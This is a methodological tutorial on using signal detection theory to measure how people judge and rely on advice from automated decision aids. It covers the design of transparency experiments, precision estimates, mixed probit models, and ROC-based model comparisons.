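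These values match the ones from advice coding because each answer either accepts or rejects the aid's advice. Answering "present" accepts the advice when the aid says "present" and rejects it when the aid says "absent", so the sign of c is reversed in the second case. The midpoint of the two cut-offs therefore measures the leaning towards "present" or "absent", and half the distance between them measures the leaning towards the aid.

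The overall rates under world coding follow from the rates after each answer. The aid says "present" on 80% of the scans with a tumour, so:

**overall hit rate = 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.525 = 0.785**

The false-alarm rate is likewise 0.20 × 0.475 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.215.

The best cut-offs also follow from the model. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the ideal β after a given answer from the aid is (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability of a signal given that answer. If the aid is right 93% of the time and a signal is present in half the cases, p is 0.93 after "present" and β is about 0.075. Dividing the natural logarithm of β by the person's own d′ gives the cut-off, c. With a d′ of 2.2, the ideal cut-offs are about −1.2 after "present" and 1.2 after "absent".

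Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how close people come to this ideal. In three experiments, a total of 113 people judged whether images made of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue, both alone and with an aid that was right 93% of the time. With orange treated as the signal, the estimated cut-offs were −0.54 when the aid's advice was "orange" and 0.60 when it was "blue", compared with ideal values of −1.19 and 1.19. People moved their cut-offs in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. Under advice coding this would be a c of roughly −0.57, so people can be biased towards accepting advice but less than is ideal.

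Bartlett and McCarley also used people's unaided performance to calculate the d′ people would have reached with each of seven strategies. The table shows how far each prediction exceeded the d′ people achieved with the aid, with all three experiments combined.

| Strategy | Predicted minus actual d′ |
|---|---|
| Combine your evidence with the aid's, giving more weight to the better source | 1.00 |
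| Combine the two with equal weight | 0.92 |
| Use the ideal pair of cut-offs | 0.69 |
| Answer "blue" only if you and the aid both judge it blue | 0.46 |
| Always follow whichever of you is better | 0.29 |
| When you disagree, follow the aid 93% of the time | 0.11 |
| When you disagree, toss a coin | −0.27 |

The aid raised d′ by 0.54 on average, but people would have done even better by following either their own judgment or the aid's, whichever was more accurate. For most of them, that would have meant copying the aid without looking at the dots. Copying a 93%-reliable aid gives a d′ of about 3 under world coding but 0 under advice coding.

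In two of the three experiments, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, with higher numbers meaning it was more likely to be right. People seem to have ignored this number. The aid raised d′ by about as much without it (0.55) as with it (0.48 and 0.58).

It is less certain that people were moving a cut-off. A model in which each person defers to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, however strong their own evidence, fitted the data equally well. Bartlett and McCarley found this model less plausible because it fitted best when those shares were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, as though people had no common tendency.

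The distinction matters for advice coding because blind deference changes d′, whereas moving a cut-off does not. An operator might accept 80% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, then stop reading on half the missions and accept whatever the aid recommends. The acceptance rates would rise to 90% and 75%, so c would fall from −0.42 to −0.98, but d′ would also fall, from 0.84 to 0.61. A lower d′ may therefore mean only that the operator is evaluating less of the advice, and is still as good at telling right from wrong in the cases they do evaluate.

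In a later study, *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. Only the two better aids improved people's discrimination. Yet people came closest to the best performance possible with each aid when they used the 60% aid, because they were right to give its advice little weight. They also gave too little weight to the better aids' advice, and so missed much of the benefit.

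### Reliance measures from human–computer interaction

Researchers in human–computer interaction seldom report d′ and c, but several of their measures contain the same information. Many researchers ask for a first answer before showing the advice. Without that first answer, they can't tell whether someone whose final answer matches the aid's relied on the aid or already held the same view (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*).

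Two of the measures they describe, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced, correspond directly to revision coding when there are only two possible answers:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches to the advice. This is H.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person keeps the first answer. This is 1 − F.

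Writing A for relative AI reliance and S for relative self-reliance, the conversion is:

**d′ = z(A) + z(S)**

**c = ½[z(S) − z(A)]**

In the invented example, showing the reasoning raises A from 0.50 to 0.75 and lowers S from 0.75 to 0.50. Together, these changes are purely a shift in bias, but someone who looked only at A would conclude that the display had made reliance more appropriate.

Casolin and colleagues report that in Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, explanations that highlighted important features raised A but did not significantly change S. If S stayed the same, d′ rose by the increase in z(A) and c fell by half that amount, so people became both more discerning and more inclined to accept advice. But the non-significant result doesn't establish that S stayed the same, and a modest fall in S could cancel some or all of the gain in d′.

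Research on medical decision aids often counts "consultations" instead. A consultation is positive if a wrong first answer becomes right after the advice, and negative if a right answer becomes wrong. If there are only two possible answers and people never abandon an answer the aid shares, positive consultations are the hits in revision coding and negative ones are the false alarms. The example has 48 positive and 14 negative consultations with the plain display, and 72 positive and 28 negative with the reasoning shown.

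These counts also depend on how many opportunities there were for each kind of change. H is the number of positive consultations divided by the 96 cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice right. F is the number of negative consultations divided by the 56 cases in which the first answer was right and the advice wrong. A study that reports only the surplus of positive over negative consultations, which here rises from 34 to 44, makes the display look helpful but omits the numbers needed to tell whether people judged the advice better or just followed it more.

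## Designing the experiment

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have used the vehicle task from the opening example in a series of experiments on transparency. For each experiment, they had to decide on the displays, the aid's errors, the instructions and the order of the missions. A poor choice can make sensitivity or bias appear to change when it hasn't, or hide a real change.

### What participants see

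A map shows the two vehicles' routes to the search area and their scores for travel time, discoverability and fuel use. Lower scores are better. Another window shows the importance of each score as a percentage. Four symbols on the map mark environmental factors such as rain. A symbol on a vehicle's route changes one of that vehicle's scores by the amount printed beside the symbol, while a symbol off both routes has no effect.

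The decision aid, named the Recommender, combines all this to recommend Plan A over Plan B. The raw information stays on the screen, so a participant can always solve the mission without the aid. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the two displays differed in how much of the aid's working they showed:

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of each score | Table with larger rows for more important scores | Same |
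| Which vehicle the aid rates higher | Plan A only | Plan A, plus "better" and "poorer" labels and a green border for each score |
| The aid's calculated scores | Not shown | Three bar graphs comparing the vehicles |
| Environmental factors the aid considered | Not shown | A symbol above the bar, with the amount added or subtracted |

The high-transparency display adds several things at once, so if results differ between the two displays, we can't tell which addition caused the difference. The labels and green borders, for example, might make the advice more persuasive without making it easier to check. Gegoff and colleagues made a narrower comparison in their 2023 experiment, where the displays differed only in the green borders and the steps behind the calculated scores.

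The layout can also affect bias. Plan A was always on the left of the graphs, so a habit of favouring the left-hand bars would look like a bias towards accepting advice. Only the high-transparency display had graphs, so this habit could lower c for that display alone and be mistaken for an effect of seeing the aid's reasoning. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by highlighting the recommended vehicle, which could appear on either side.

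### Harmful and harmless errors

Suppose travel time carries 80% of the weight, and the map shows 20 minutes for the aerial vehicle and 24 for the seagoing one. Rain on the aerial route adds 6 minutes, so the seagoing vehicle is better. The Recommender doesn't account for the rain, so it recommends the aerial vehicle.

With low transparency, the participant can find this mistake only by working out the 26 minutes without help. With high transparency, the graph gives the aerial vehicle a score of 20 with no rain symbol above the bar, even though the map shows rain on its route. The Recommender can also include a factor but miscalculate its effect. The rain symbol would then appear with the wrong value, perhaps +3, and the bar would show 23.

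If the rain added only 2 minutes, the aerial vehicle would still be faster at 22 minutes, so missing the rain would be harmless. The experimenters put harmless errors into 10% of the missions with correct advice. Without these errors, every visible error would mean that the advice was wrong, and participants could choose Plan B as soon as they noticed a missing symbol. High transparency would then raise d′ by making errors easier to spot, even if participants never checked whether the errors mattered.

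Including harmless errors with 10% of right recommendations is a fairly weak deterrent to rejecting advice whenever an error appears. With 75 right recommendations and 25 wrong ones, this gives seven or eight harmless errors, so about three-quarters of all errors still come with wrong advice. A participant who spotted every error and always chose Plan B in response would accept about 90% of right advice and no wrong advice. In Gegoff and colleagues' 2025 experiment, roughly half the errors were harmless, which makes this shortcut much less useful.

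In the 2023 experiment, participants also had to say whether the aid's information was accurate. Accepting correct advice counted as a hit only if they also answered this question correctly. This tests whether people understood the advice, but it means that someone who accepts correct advice without noticing a harmless error scores a miss. A display that makes such errors easier to see can therefore raise the hit rate even if people accept the advice just as often. The 2025 experiment asked about the information after the participant had chosen a vehicle, so it measured the ability to judge advice separately from the ability to spot errors.

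### Reliability and precision

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* set the aid's reliability at 75% because people are more likely to rely on an aid that is right over 70% of the time, and because 25 wrong recommendations per display would still provide enough data.

A less reliable aid would provide more wrong recommendations, but participants might learn to ignore it. Even the 75% aid was less accurate than the participants, who chose the right vehicle on 82–84% of practice missions without it. A highly reliable aid provides few wrong recommendations. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) used an 80% aid and 50 missions per display, which leaves only ten wrong recommendations for each display. With so few, an experiment may fail to detect a change in false alarms.

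A standard formula shows how much the number of trials matters. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, give this approximation, which Gourevitch and Galanter published in 1967:

**variance of d′ ≈ H(1 − H) / [R × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [W × φ(z(F))²]**

R and W are the numbers of right and wrong recommendations, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve at the given point. For a participant with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, the heights are 0.280 and 0.399. With 75 right and 25 wrong recommendations, the calculation is:

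**0.16 / (75 × 0.280²) + 0.25 / (25 × 0.399²) = 0.027 + 0.063 = 0.090**

The standard error of d′ is the square root of its variance, or 0.30. Since c is the negative of half the sum of the same two z values, its standard error is half as large, 0.15.

About 70% of the variance in estimated d′ comes from the 25 wrong recommendations. A participant who accepts half of all wrong advice in the long run could easily accept 10 or 15 of these 25 by chance. With a hit rate of 80%, the estimated d′ would be 1.09 if they accepted 10 and 0.59 if they accepted 15. The table shows how the precision of an estimate from 100 trials depends on the aid's reliability, assuming that participants accept 80% of correct recommendations and 50% of wrong ones.

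| Right / wrong recommendations | Standard error of d′ | Standard error of c | Variance due to wrong-advice trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 43% |
| 75 / 25 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 70% |
| 90 / 10 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 87% |

Adding 25 right recommendations to the 75/25 design would reduce the standard error of d′ only from 0.30 to 0.29. Adding 25 wrong ones would reduce it to 0.24, but the aid's reliability would fall to 60%. Running more missions at the same reliability also reduces the standard error, but halving it takes four times as many, and 200 missions with training already took two hours.

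For one person, the difference in d′ between two displays has a standard error of about 0.42. The improvement from 0.84 to 1.31 in the earlier invented example is barely larger, so one person's results couldn't establish it. Averaging over 64 people reduces this error to about 0.05, although differences in how people respond to the displays add to the uncertainty in the average.

These standard errors are approximate. Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, found that the formula can underestimate the variance by 10% even in fairly large samples. It can also overestimate the variance, sometimes severely. Suero and colleagues instead recommend Miller's method, which adds up the exact probability of every possible number of hits and false alarms.

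Each display also needs the same numbers of right and wrong recommendations, because the average error in d′ depends on the number of trials. Miller simulated 5,000 experiments in which everyone had a true d′ of 2.56. Half the participants had 20 trials of each kind and half had 80. The group with fewer trials had a significantly higher d′ in 8.8% of the experiments, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. This problem is hard to avoid when comparing aids of different reliability, since a better aid makes fewer errors over the same number of missions.

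"Reliability" may also mean different things in different experiments. Gegoff and colleagues counted any mission with inaccurate information as unreliable, even if the error was harmless, so their "65%" aid recommended the right vehicle more than 65% of the time.

### Instructions and feedback

Instructions can change how good participants expect the aid to be before they use it. The researchers described the 75% aid as "only reasonably reliable automation" and the 80% aid in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments as "a highly reliable system". The aids differed by only five percentage points, but the second description gives people more reason to accept advice. Comparing c between these experiments would therefore mix the effects of the displays with those of the wording.

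The same problem can arise within an experiment. Gegoff and colleagues told one group that errors might be "relatively common" and the other that they might happen "occasionally". These descriptions were accurate, but any difference between the groups could come from the description as well as from experience with the aid. An experiment that compares displays should give all participants the same description. Giving an exact figure would make their expectations more uniform, but it would also add the kind of accuracy disclosure that Kunar and colleagues tested.

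All groups also need the same training about the aid's errors. If only the high-transparency group learns that the aid sometimes misses rain, that group could do better because it knows what to look for, not because it can see the aid's reasoning. Gegoff and colleagues told all participants which kinds of error the aid could make.

In all these experiments, participants learned after each mission whether they had chosen the right vehicle and whether any recommendation they received was right. This feedback lets them discover how reliable the aid is and which signs of error matter. Without feedback, a new display might appear useless because nobody had learned to read it. But operators in many real jobs learn the outcome late or never, so the experiments may overestimate how well they would use the display.

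Feedback should also be the same for every display. In the 2025 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, groups that saw extra information about the vehicles also received feedback on whether that information was accurate. The group without extra information received no such feedback, so if the informed groups did better, the additional feedback could be part of the reason.

### Time limits and timeouts

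A time limit keeps the experiment to a manageable length and prevents participants from checking every calculation at leisure. The limits in the vehicle experiments range from 12 to 60 seconds. Participants may solve every mission themselves if the limit is very long, which would make the aid's reasoning appear to add nothing, but a very short limit may leave them no time to read the reasoning.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* allowed participants 25 seconds to answer and scored a timeout as an incorrect response. A timeout therefore counts as a rejection when the advice is right and as an acceptance when it is wrong, although the participant did neither. Suppose someone accepts 80% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice when they answer, but runs out of time on 10% of missions with each kind of advice. The recorded hit rate is then 72% and the false-alarm rate is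 55%, so the estimated d′ falls from 0.84 to 0.46 and c changes from −0.42 to −0.35.

A display that helps people answer sooner can therefore raise d′ by reducing timeouts, even if they are no better at judging the advice. Timeouts were probably uncommon with the 25-second limit, because correct decisions took about 14 seconds on average in unaided practice. Tatasciore and Loft compared this limit with a 12-second one in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, and timeouts matter more at the shorter limit.

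Leaving timeouts out of the calculation avoids counting them as decisions, but it makes the remaining missions easier on average, because people are more likely to run out of time on hard ones. Researchers can report the number of timeouts for each display and calculate d′ and c both with and without them. If the two calculations lead to different conclusions, the display may have changed how quickly people decide rather than their judgment.

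Gegoff and colleagues (2023) excluded three people who had answered more than 5% of the missions in under a second. This rule removes people who were clicking through the experiment, but a persuasive display could also lead people to accept advice without reading it. Excluding them might then remove some of the effect under study. Comparing the number of exclusions between displays could help detect this.

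### Who sees which display, and when

Researchers can show both displays to the same people (a within-subjects design) or show each display to a different group (a between-subjects design). A within-subjects design is usually more precise because each person serves as their own comparison. In the experiment with the 75% aid, 64 participants saw both displays without confidence information, and the average difference in d′ between the displays had a standard error of about 0.10. Because d′ varied between people with a standard deviation of about 1, using two separate groups of 64 would have given a standard error of about 0.18.

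Groups can also differ in how much they can benefit from transparency. According to *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), transparency improved the use of advice only among people who were better at controlling their attention. If one group happens to include more of these people, its display will look better than it is. Random assignment makes a large imbalance unlikely but can't rule it out in small groups.

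Separate groups prevent one display from influencing how people use the other. Someone who has seen the Recommender miss rain in the graphs may keep checking the map for rain after the graphs disappear. This would raise d′ for the low-transparency display and make transparency look less useful. Gegoff and colleagues avoided the problem in 2023 by giving each person only one display.

A within-subjects experiment can present the displays in separate blocks or mix them from mission to mission. Mixing spreads practice and tiredness evenly over both displays, but participants have to keep changing how they read the screen. Tatasciore and colleagues mixed the displays in their first experiment and, unlike in their earlier work, found no difference in sensitivity. They suggested that mixing may have kept people from developing a consistent way of using the graphs.

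That experiment can't establish mixing as the cause, because it also gave participants six seconds to study the conditions before the advice appeared. They could have worked out which factors mattered before they saw the aid's reasoning. The second experiment used separate blocks but also removed the preview, so it doesn't isolate the effect of mixing either. Mixing also prevents a questionnaire at the end of a block from measuring trust in each display separately.

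When each display is shown in a separate block, the order of the blocks has to vary between participants. In both experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, people accepted more of the correct advice in their last block than in their first. If everyone had started with low transparency, some of the improvement from practice would have looked like a benefit of high transparency. Counterbalancing, in which half the participants start with each display, removes the average effect of practice from the comparison.

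Counterbalancing doesn't remove carry-over that works in only one direction, such as learning from the graphs what to check on the map. Comparing only the first blocks can reveal this carry-over, because nobody has yet seen the other display, but it loses the precision of a within-subjects design. It also doesn't help if people need more than one block to learn to use the graphs. Participants in these experiments had only 20 unaided practice missions, and Tatasciore and colleagues acknowledge that their skills were still improving during the main task.

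Experimenters also need to balance the missions across blocks, because easier missions in one block could raise its d′. Researchers matched the blocks on the importance of the scores, the number of relevant factors and the types of error. They also gave participants in different conditions the same random order of missions, which is called yoking. Without yoking, one group might see several wrong recommendations at the start and become suspicious, while another saw them near the end.

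### Control conditions

A comparison of two displays can show that d′ or c changed, but several explanations may remain. Control conditions help to exclude them.

**Unaided missions** measure how well people do the task alone. Someone who ignores the aid and chooses the right vehicle 83% of the time will still accept 83% of right advice, because it matches their own choice. They will also accept 17% of wrong advice, when they make the wrong choice themselves. Under advice coding this gives a d′ of about 1.9 and a c of 0, so a d′ of 1.9 is not evidence that anyone used the aid's reasoning.

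The 20 practice missions are only a rough benchmark because they come before the main task and people improve with experience. A full block of unaided missions, in counterbalanced order, is a better one. The 2025 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues included an unaided block for the group that received no extra information. If d′ with the transparent display exceeds the unaided benchmark, participants' solving the missions without the aid is unlikely to fully explain it.

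**Showing the same information without a recommendation** tests whether the graphs help people judge advice or only help them solve missions. The bars do some of the arithmetic, which could be useful even without advice. Gegoff and colleagues gave each group one block with recommendations and one without, while keeping the group's level of information the same. The experimenter still knows which vehicle the aid would have recommended, so can calculate H and F from how often people choose that vehicle. If the graphs raise d′ equally in both blocks, they are probably just helping with the arithmetic. If c falls only when the recommendation is present, people are responding to the recommendation and not just to the scores. However, the comparison doesn't fully separate these effects, because the bars can still suggest which vehicle is better.

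**Sham explanations** test whether people accept more advice merely because an explanation is present. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) highlighted random words in a text, the same number as in the real explanation, and even this increased trust in the machine's predictions. If a sham lowers c as much as a real explanation does, the explanation's content isn't needed to account for the shift. If only the real explanation raises d′, people are getting something useful from its content.

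The sham explanation has to look plausible. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged the size of a model's errors, and some received an explanation written for a different case. Accuracy was 48% with the real explanations, 46% with the mismatched ones and 45% with none. These differences were too small to distinguish from chance, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a benefit from the real explanations.

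In the vehicle task, a graph from another mission would be a poor sham explanation, because its scores would visibly not match the map and could make people reject the advice. A bar graph of the vehicles' original scores, before any adjustment for rain or other factors, might work better. It would look like an explanation and match the map, but it would not show which factors the Recommender had considered.

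## Testing which of the two measures changed

Researchers can test for a change in sensitivity (d′) or bias (c) by calculating both measures for each participant and comparing them between displays, or by fitting a single regression model to every decision. Either method can show that both measures changed, but not that people changed their behaviour in two separate ways, because a single change in behaviour sometimes moves both measures.

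### d′ and c for each participant

For each participant, the researcher subtracts d′ with the plain display from d′ with the transparent one. A paired t-test compares the average of these differences with its standard error. A second t-test does the same for c. If the experiment has more than one factor, an analysis of variance (ANOVA) replaces the t-tests. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* used a mixed ANOVA because all 131 participants saw both displays but only 67 received confidence information.

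This analysis is easy to run and explain. However, *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* points out that it gives every participant equal weight, even if some completed far fewer trials, and that it can't easily include variables that change from trial to trial, such as response time. It also needs a correction for acceptance rates of 0 or 1, and *Assessing the distortions introduced when calculating d'* (Chen, Daly and colleagues, 2024) found in simulations that sample size and task difficulty can distort d′ too.

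### The mixed probit model

The regression predicts whether a participant will accept a particular recommendation. Let R be 1 if the advice is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let T be 1 for the transparent display and 0 for the plain one. The model is:

**P(accept) = Φ(α + βR + γT + δRT)**

Φ is the reverse of the z-transform: it turns a position on the normal scale back into a proportion. A regression that uses it is a probit regression. Putting in the values of R and T gives the z value of each acceptance rate:

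| | z(F), wrong advice | z(H), right advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain display | α | α + β | β |
| Transparent display | α + γ | α + β + γ + δ | β + δ |

The interaction δ is therefore the change in d′. Bias is minus half the sum of the two z values in a row, so it goes from −(α + β/2) to −(α + γ + (β + δ)/2), and:

**change in c = −γ − δ/2**

*Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments* (Samara, 2026) gives the same formulas for speed-dating, where the signal is the other person's interest.

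γ is the change in z(F), not the change in bias. The table below applies the model to the earlier example of 400 recommendations, with baseline rates of 0.80 and 0.50, and adds a case in which only the hit rate rises.

| | H | F | γ | δ (change in d′) | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only bias changes | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.00 | −0.33 |
| Only sensitivity changes | 0.86 | 0.41 | −0.23 | 0.47 | −0.01 |
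| Only the hit rate rises | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.33 | −0.17 |

In the second row, γ is clearly negative although bias has hardly changed, and in the third, γ is zero although c has fallen. Coding R as −½ and +½ instead of 0 and 1 corrects this mismatch. The interaction is still the change in d′, but γ becomes the change in c with its sign reversed, so the software's standard error for γ is also the standard error for the change in bias.

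The model is "mixed" because it also estimates how people and missions differ. In the notation of common R packages, a full version for the vehicle task would be:

`accept ~ right * transparent + (right * transparent | person) + (transparent | mission)`

The first bracket gives each person their own sensitivity, bias and response to the new display. The second allows some recommendations to be more likely to be accepted than others, and the display to have a larger effect for some missions. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) explains step by step how to fit such models.

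Each person's estimates are based partly on everyone else's data. Someone who rejected all 25 wrong recommendations therefore gets a low but finite z(F), pulled towards the rest of the group, and there is no need to add half a trial. Samara prefers a Bayesian version, which starts from mild assumptions about plausible values and so handles sparse data better, but considers ordinary estimation a reasonable alternative. *Generalized linear mixed modeling of signal detection theory* (Rabe, 2018) showed gains in power and precision over the traditional method in an example analysis.

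The mixed model usually gives a larger d′, because differences between missions lower only the per-person value. If the appeal of the advice varies across missions with a standard deviation of 0.75, a d′ of 1.0 in the mixed model corresponds to 0.80 in the per-person calculation.

Many researchers fit a logistic regression, which uses logistic curves instead of normal ones. The coefficients are then in log odds and are roughly 1.7 times as large, so the baseline d′ of 0.84 becomes 1.39. At moderate rates the conclusions barely change, since the pure shift in bias in the first row of the table produces a logit interaction of only 0.07. The choice of model matters more at extreme rates. If a display led people to accept 95% of wrong advice and 99.4% of right advice, d′ would still be 0.84, but the difference in log odds would rise from 1.39 to about 2.09. Discrimination would then appear to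 improve under the logit model but not under the probit model.

### When only the hit rate rises

Suppose that showing the reasoning raises the hit rate from 0.80 to 0.88 and leaves the false-alarm rate at 0.50. This is the most common ambiguous result, and *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* is one of several vehicle experiments that found roughly this pattern. Since z(F) is 0 throughout, the calculation is short:

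- d′ rises from 0.84 to 1.18, because z(H) has risen by 0.33.
- c falls from −0.42 to −0.59, because c contains minus half of z(H).

Participants changed only in accepting more right advice. A paper might report this as two findings, that people became better at judging the advice and that they became more inclined to agree with it. But whenever F stays the same, c must fall by exactly half as much as d′ rises, so the test on c adds no information about behaviour beyond the test on d′.

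The equal-variance model allows more than one explanation of the result. The display may have made right advice seem sounder and left wrong advice and the cut-off unchanged. The neutral point then moves up by 0.17 because the curves are further apart, so c falls even though nobody has lowered the cut-off. Or the display may have made right advice seem sounder and wrong advice less sound by equal amounts, while people lowered their cut-off just enough to accept wrong advice as often as before. Both explanations predict the same acceptance rates because the evidence scale has no fixed zero.

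Researchers should therefore always report H and F alongside d′ and c. Here, H and F show that people agreed with right advice more often and with wrong advice as often as before.

### Verify or guess

Signal detection theory assumes that people weigh evidence on a continuous scale. They might do something simpler. An operator could check the aid's calculation and either confirm that Plan A is right or fail to reach a conclusion, in which case the operator falls back on a habit of accepting a certain share of advice. Let v be the share of right advice that the operator verifies, and g the probability of accepting advice that remains unverified. Wrong advice can never be verified, so:

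**H = v + (1 − v)g**

**F = g**

The baseline rates of 0.80 and 0.50 give g = 0.50 and v = (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60. With the transparent display, g is still 0.50 and v is 0.76. In this model, the display helped the operator confirm more of the correct advice but did not change the operator's leaning towards accepting.

That account of bar charts is plausible. The charts make it quicker to follow a sound calculation to the end, which would help when the advice is right, but they don't help an operator who fails to notice that a rain symbol is missing.

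Other models of the same kind lead to different conclusions. In one, the operator can catch errors but never confirm that advice is right, and in another, the operator does both equally often. The table shows how each model accounts for the same four acceptance rates.

| Model | Ability to judge advice | Leaning towards accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-variance model | d′ rises from 0.84 to 1.18 | c falls from −0.42 to −0.59 |
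| Verifies right advice only | 60% to 76% of right advice | Accepts 50% of the rest, unchanged |
| Catches wrong advice only | 38% to 43% of wrong advice | Accepts 80% to 88% of the rest |
| Does both equally often | 30% to 38% of each | Accepts 71% to 81% of the rest |

Sensitivity improved under all four models, though by very different amounts. Response bias changed under some models but not others, so the claim that transparency makes people more inclined to agree can depend on the model as well as the data.

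### Telling the models apart with ROC curves

Each of these models fits the data perfectly when each display has only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. Telling the models apart requires more points on the ROC, the curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate.

In the verify-or-guess model, the ROC is a straight line that rises from H = v to H = 1. It starts at v because the operator still accepts all the verified advice when g is 0. In the equal-variance model, the ROC is a curve that starts at H = 0. The table gives the hit rates that the two models predict at different false-alarm rates when both are fitted to the example.

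| F | Plain: verify or guess | Plain: equal variance | Transparent: verify or guess | Transparent: equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The predictions differ most when people are reluctant to accept advice. An experimenter can create this reluctance through the payoffs, for example by deducting five points for accepting wrong advice and only one for rejecting right advice. If the hit rate with the plain display falls well below 60%, the operator cannot have been verifying 60% of right advice. However, people may check more carefully when mistakes are heavily penalized, which would raise v. Announcing the payoffs only after participants have finished studying the display would reduce this risk.

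Researchers can get more points on the ROC without running more trials by collecting participants' own confidence ratings, which are separate from any confidence information the aid supplies. Participants might rate each recommendation from 1 (certainly wrong) to 6 (certainly right). Counting only the 6s as acceptances gives the strictest point, counting 5s and 6s gives the next, and so on until only the 1s count as rejections. The six rating levels produce five pairs of H and F.

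The shape is easier to judge in a plot of z(H) against z(F), where normal curves produce a straight line and verify-or-guess produces one that bends upwards. Ratings are weaker evidence against verify-or-guess than payoffs are, because the model predicts a straight ROC only if people always give verified advice the top rating. Someone who avoids the ends of a scale will sometimes rate verified advice 5 or 4, which makes the ROC curved.

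A similar dispute arose in research on reasoning. People accept believable conclusions more readily than unbelievable ones, whether or not they follow from the premises, and believability also seemed to affect how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones. In *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) recount that a signal detection study challenged every theory of the effect by showing that this difference in discrimination might be an artifact of inappropriate linear methods. They examined the question with a meta-analysis of ROC data.

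### When the two curves differ in width

The equal-variance model also fails when one curve is wider than the other. This is well documented in recognition memory, where people judge whether they have seen an item before. The evidence for old items varies about 25% more than for new ones. The same figure may not hold for advice, but it illustrates how unequal widths affect d′.

Suppose the right-advice curve is 25% wider than the wrong-advice curve and its centre is one unit higher. An operator who lowers the cut-off from 0.5 to −0.5 becomes much more willing to accept advice but no better or worse at judging it. However, d′, calculated in the usual way, falls from 0.90 to 0.70. If the right-advice curve were 20% narrower instead, the same move would raise d′ by 0.25, so a display that only made people more willing to accept advice would also appear to have improved their sensitivity.

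Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein, in *Stop using d′ and start using da*, measured how often this error leads to a false discovery. They simulated 10,000 experiments for each of 1,476 combinations of settings, always comparing two conditions with the same sensitivity but different bias. A valid test should find a difference in sensitivity about 5% of the time. d′ did so when the widths were equal, but when they were unequal the rate rose with the number of participants and trials. With 100 participants and 256 trials, it was at or near 100%, so a replication would produce the same false result.

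Their remedy is another measure of sensitivity:

**dₐ = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)]**

Here s is the width of the wrong-advice curve divided by the width of the right-advice curve. When the widths are equal, s is 1 and dₐ is the same as d′. In the example, s is 0.8 and dₐ is 0.88 for both cut-offs. The slope of the plot of z(H) against z(F) estimates s, so dₐ requires confidence ratings or another source of extra points. In the simulations with normal curves, using dₐ kept the rate of false discoveries at about 5%.

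Levi and colleagues estimate s separately for each person and exclude anyone with fewer than three usable points in either condition. With only 25 wrong recommendations per display, individual slopes would be very uncertain. The exclusions could also remove people who accept nearly everything, a serious loss in a study of whether a display makes people accept too much. An ordinal version of the mixed probit model, which predicts the rating instead of the decision to accept or reject, can estimate the widths for the whole group. Samara describes it as a straightforward extension that often also makes the estimate of d′ more precise.

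### Mistakes in drawing conclusions

**Sensitivity may have changed even if the interaction is not significant.** In the experiment with the 75% aid, the average change in d′ had a standard error of about 0.10. An experiment with that precision has an 80% chance of detecting a true change of 0.28 and will often miss a smaller one. If it found an increase of 0.10, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.10 to 0.30, which is compatible with both no effect and a fairly useful one.

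To argue that sensitivity did not change, a researcher needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses the smallest change that would matter. Suppose it is 0.2, which at the baseline rates could mean accepting about three more of every 100 right recommendations and four fewer of every 100 wrong ones. The researcher can claim equivalence if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2. An observed increase of 0.10 would fail the test, because the interval would reach 0.27. Even if the true change were zero, the study would need nearly 140 people to have an 80% chance of passing.

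Samara simulated two groups with the same sensitivity but different biases, then fitted the mixed model. The estimated difference in d′ was −0.14, with a 95% interval from −0.80 to 0.49. The difference in c was 0.30, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.64. The tutorial's table labels both differences uncertain, but its text concludes that the groups differ in bias rather than sensitivity. This conclusion matches how Samara built the simulation, but the model's estimates do not establish it.

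**A finding that false alarms did not change is often weak, because participants receive few wrong recommendations.** If 64 people each receive 25 wrong recommendations per display and accept half of them, and the display's true effect on F varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average change in F has a 95% margin of error of about four points. The true change must be about six points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With ten wrong recommendations per display, it must be nearly nine points.

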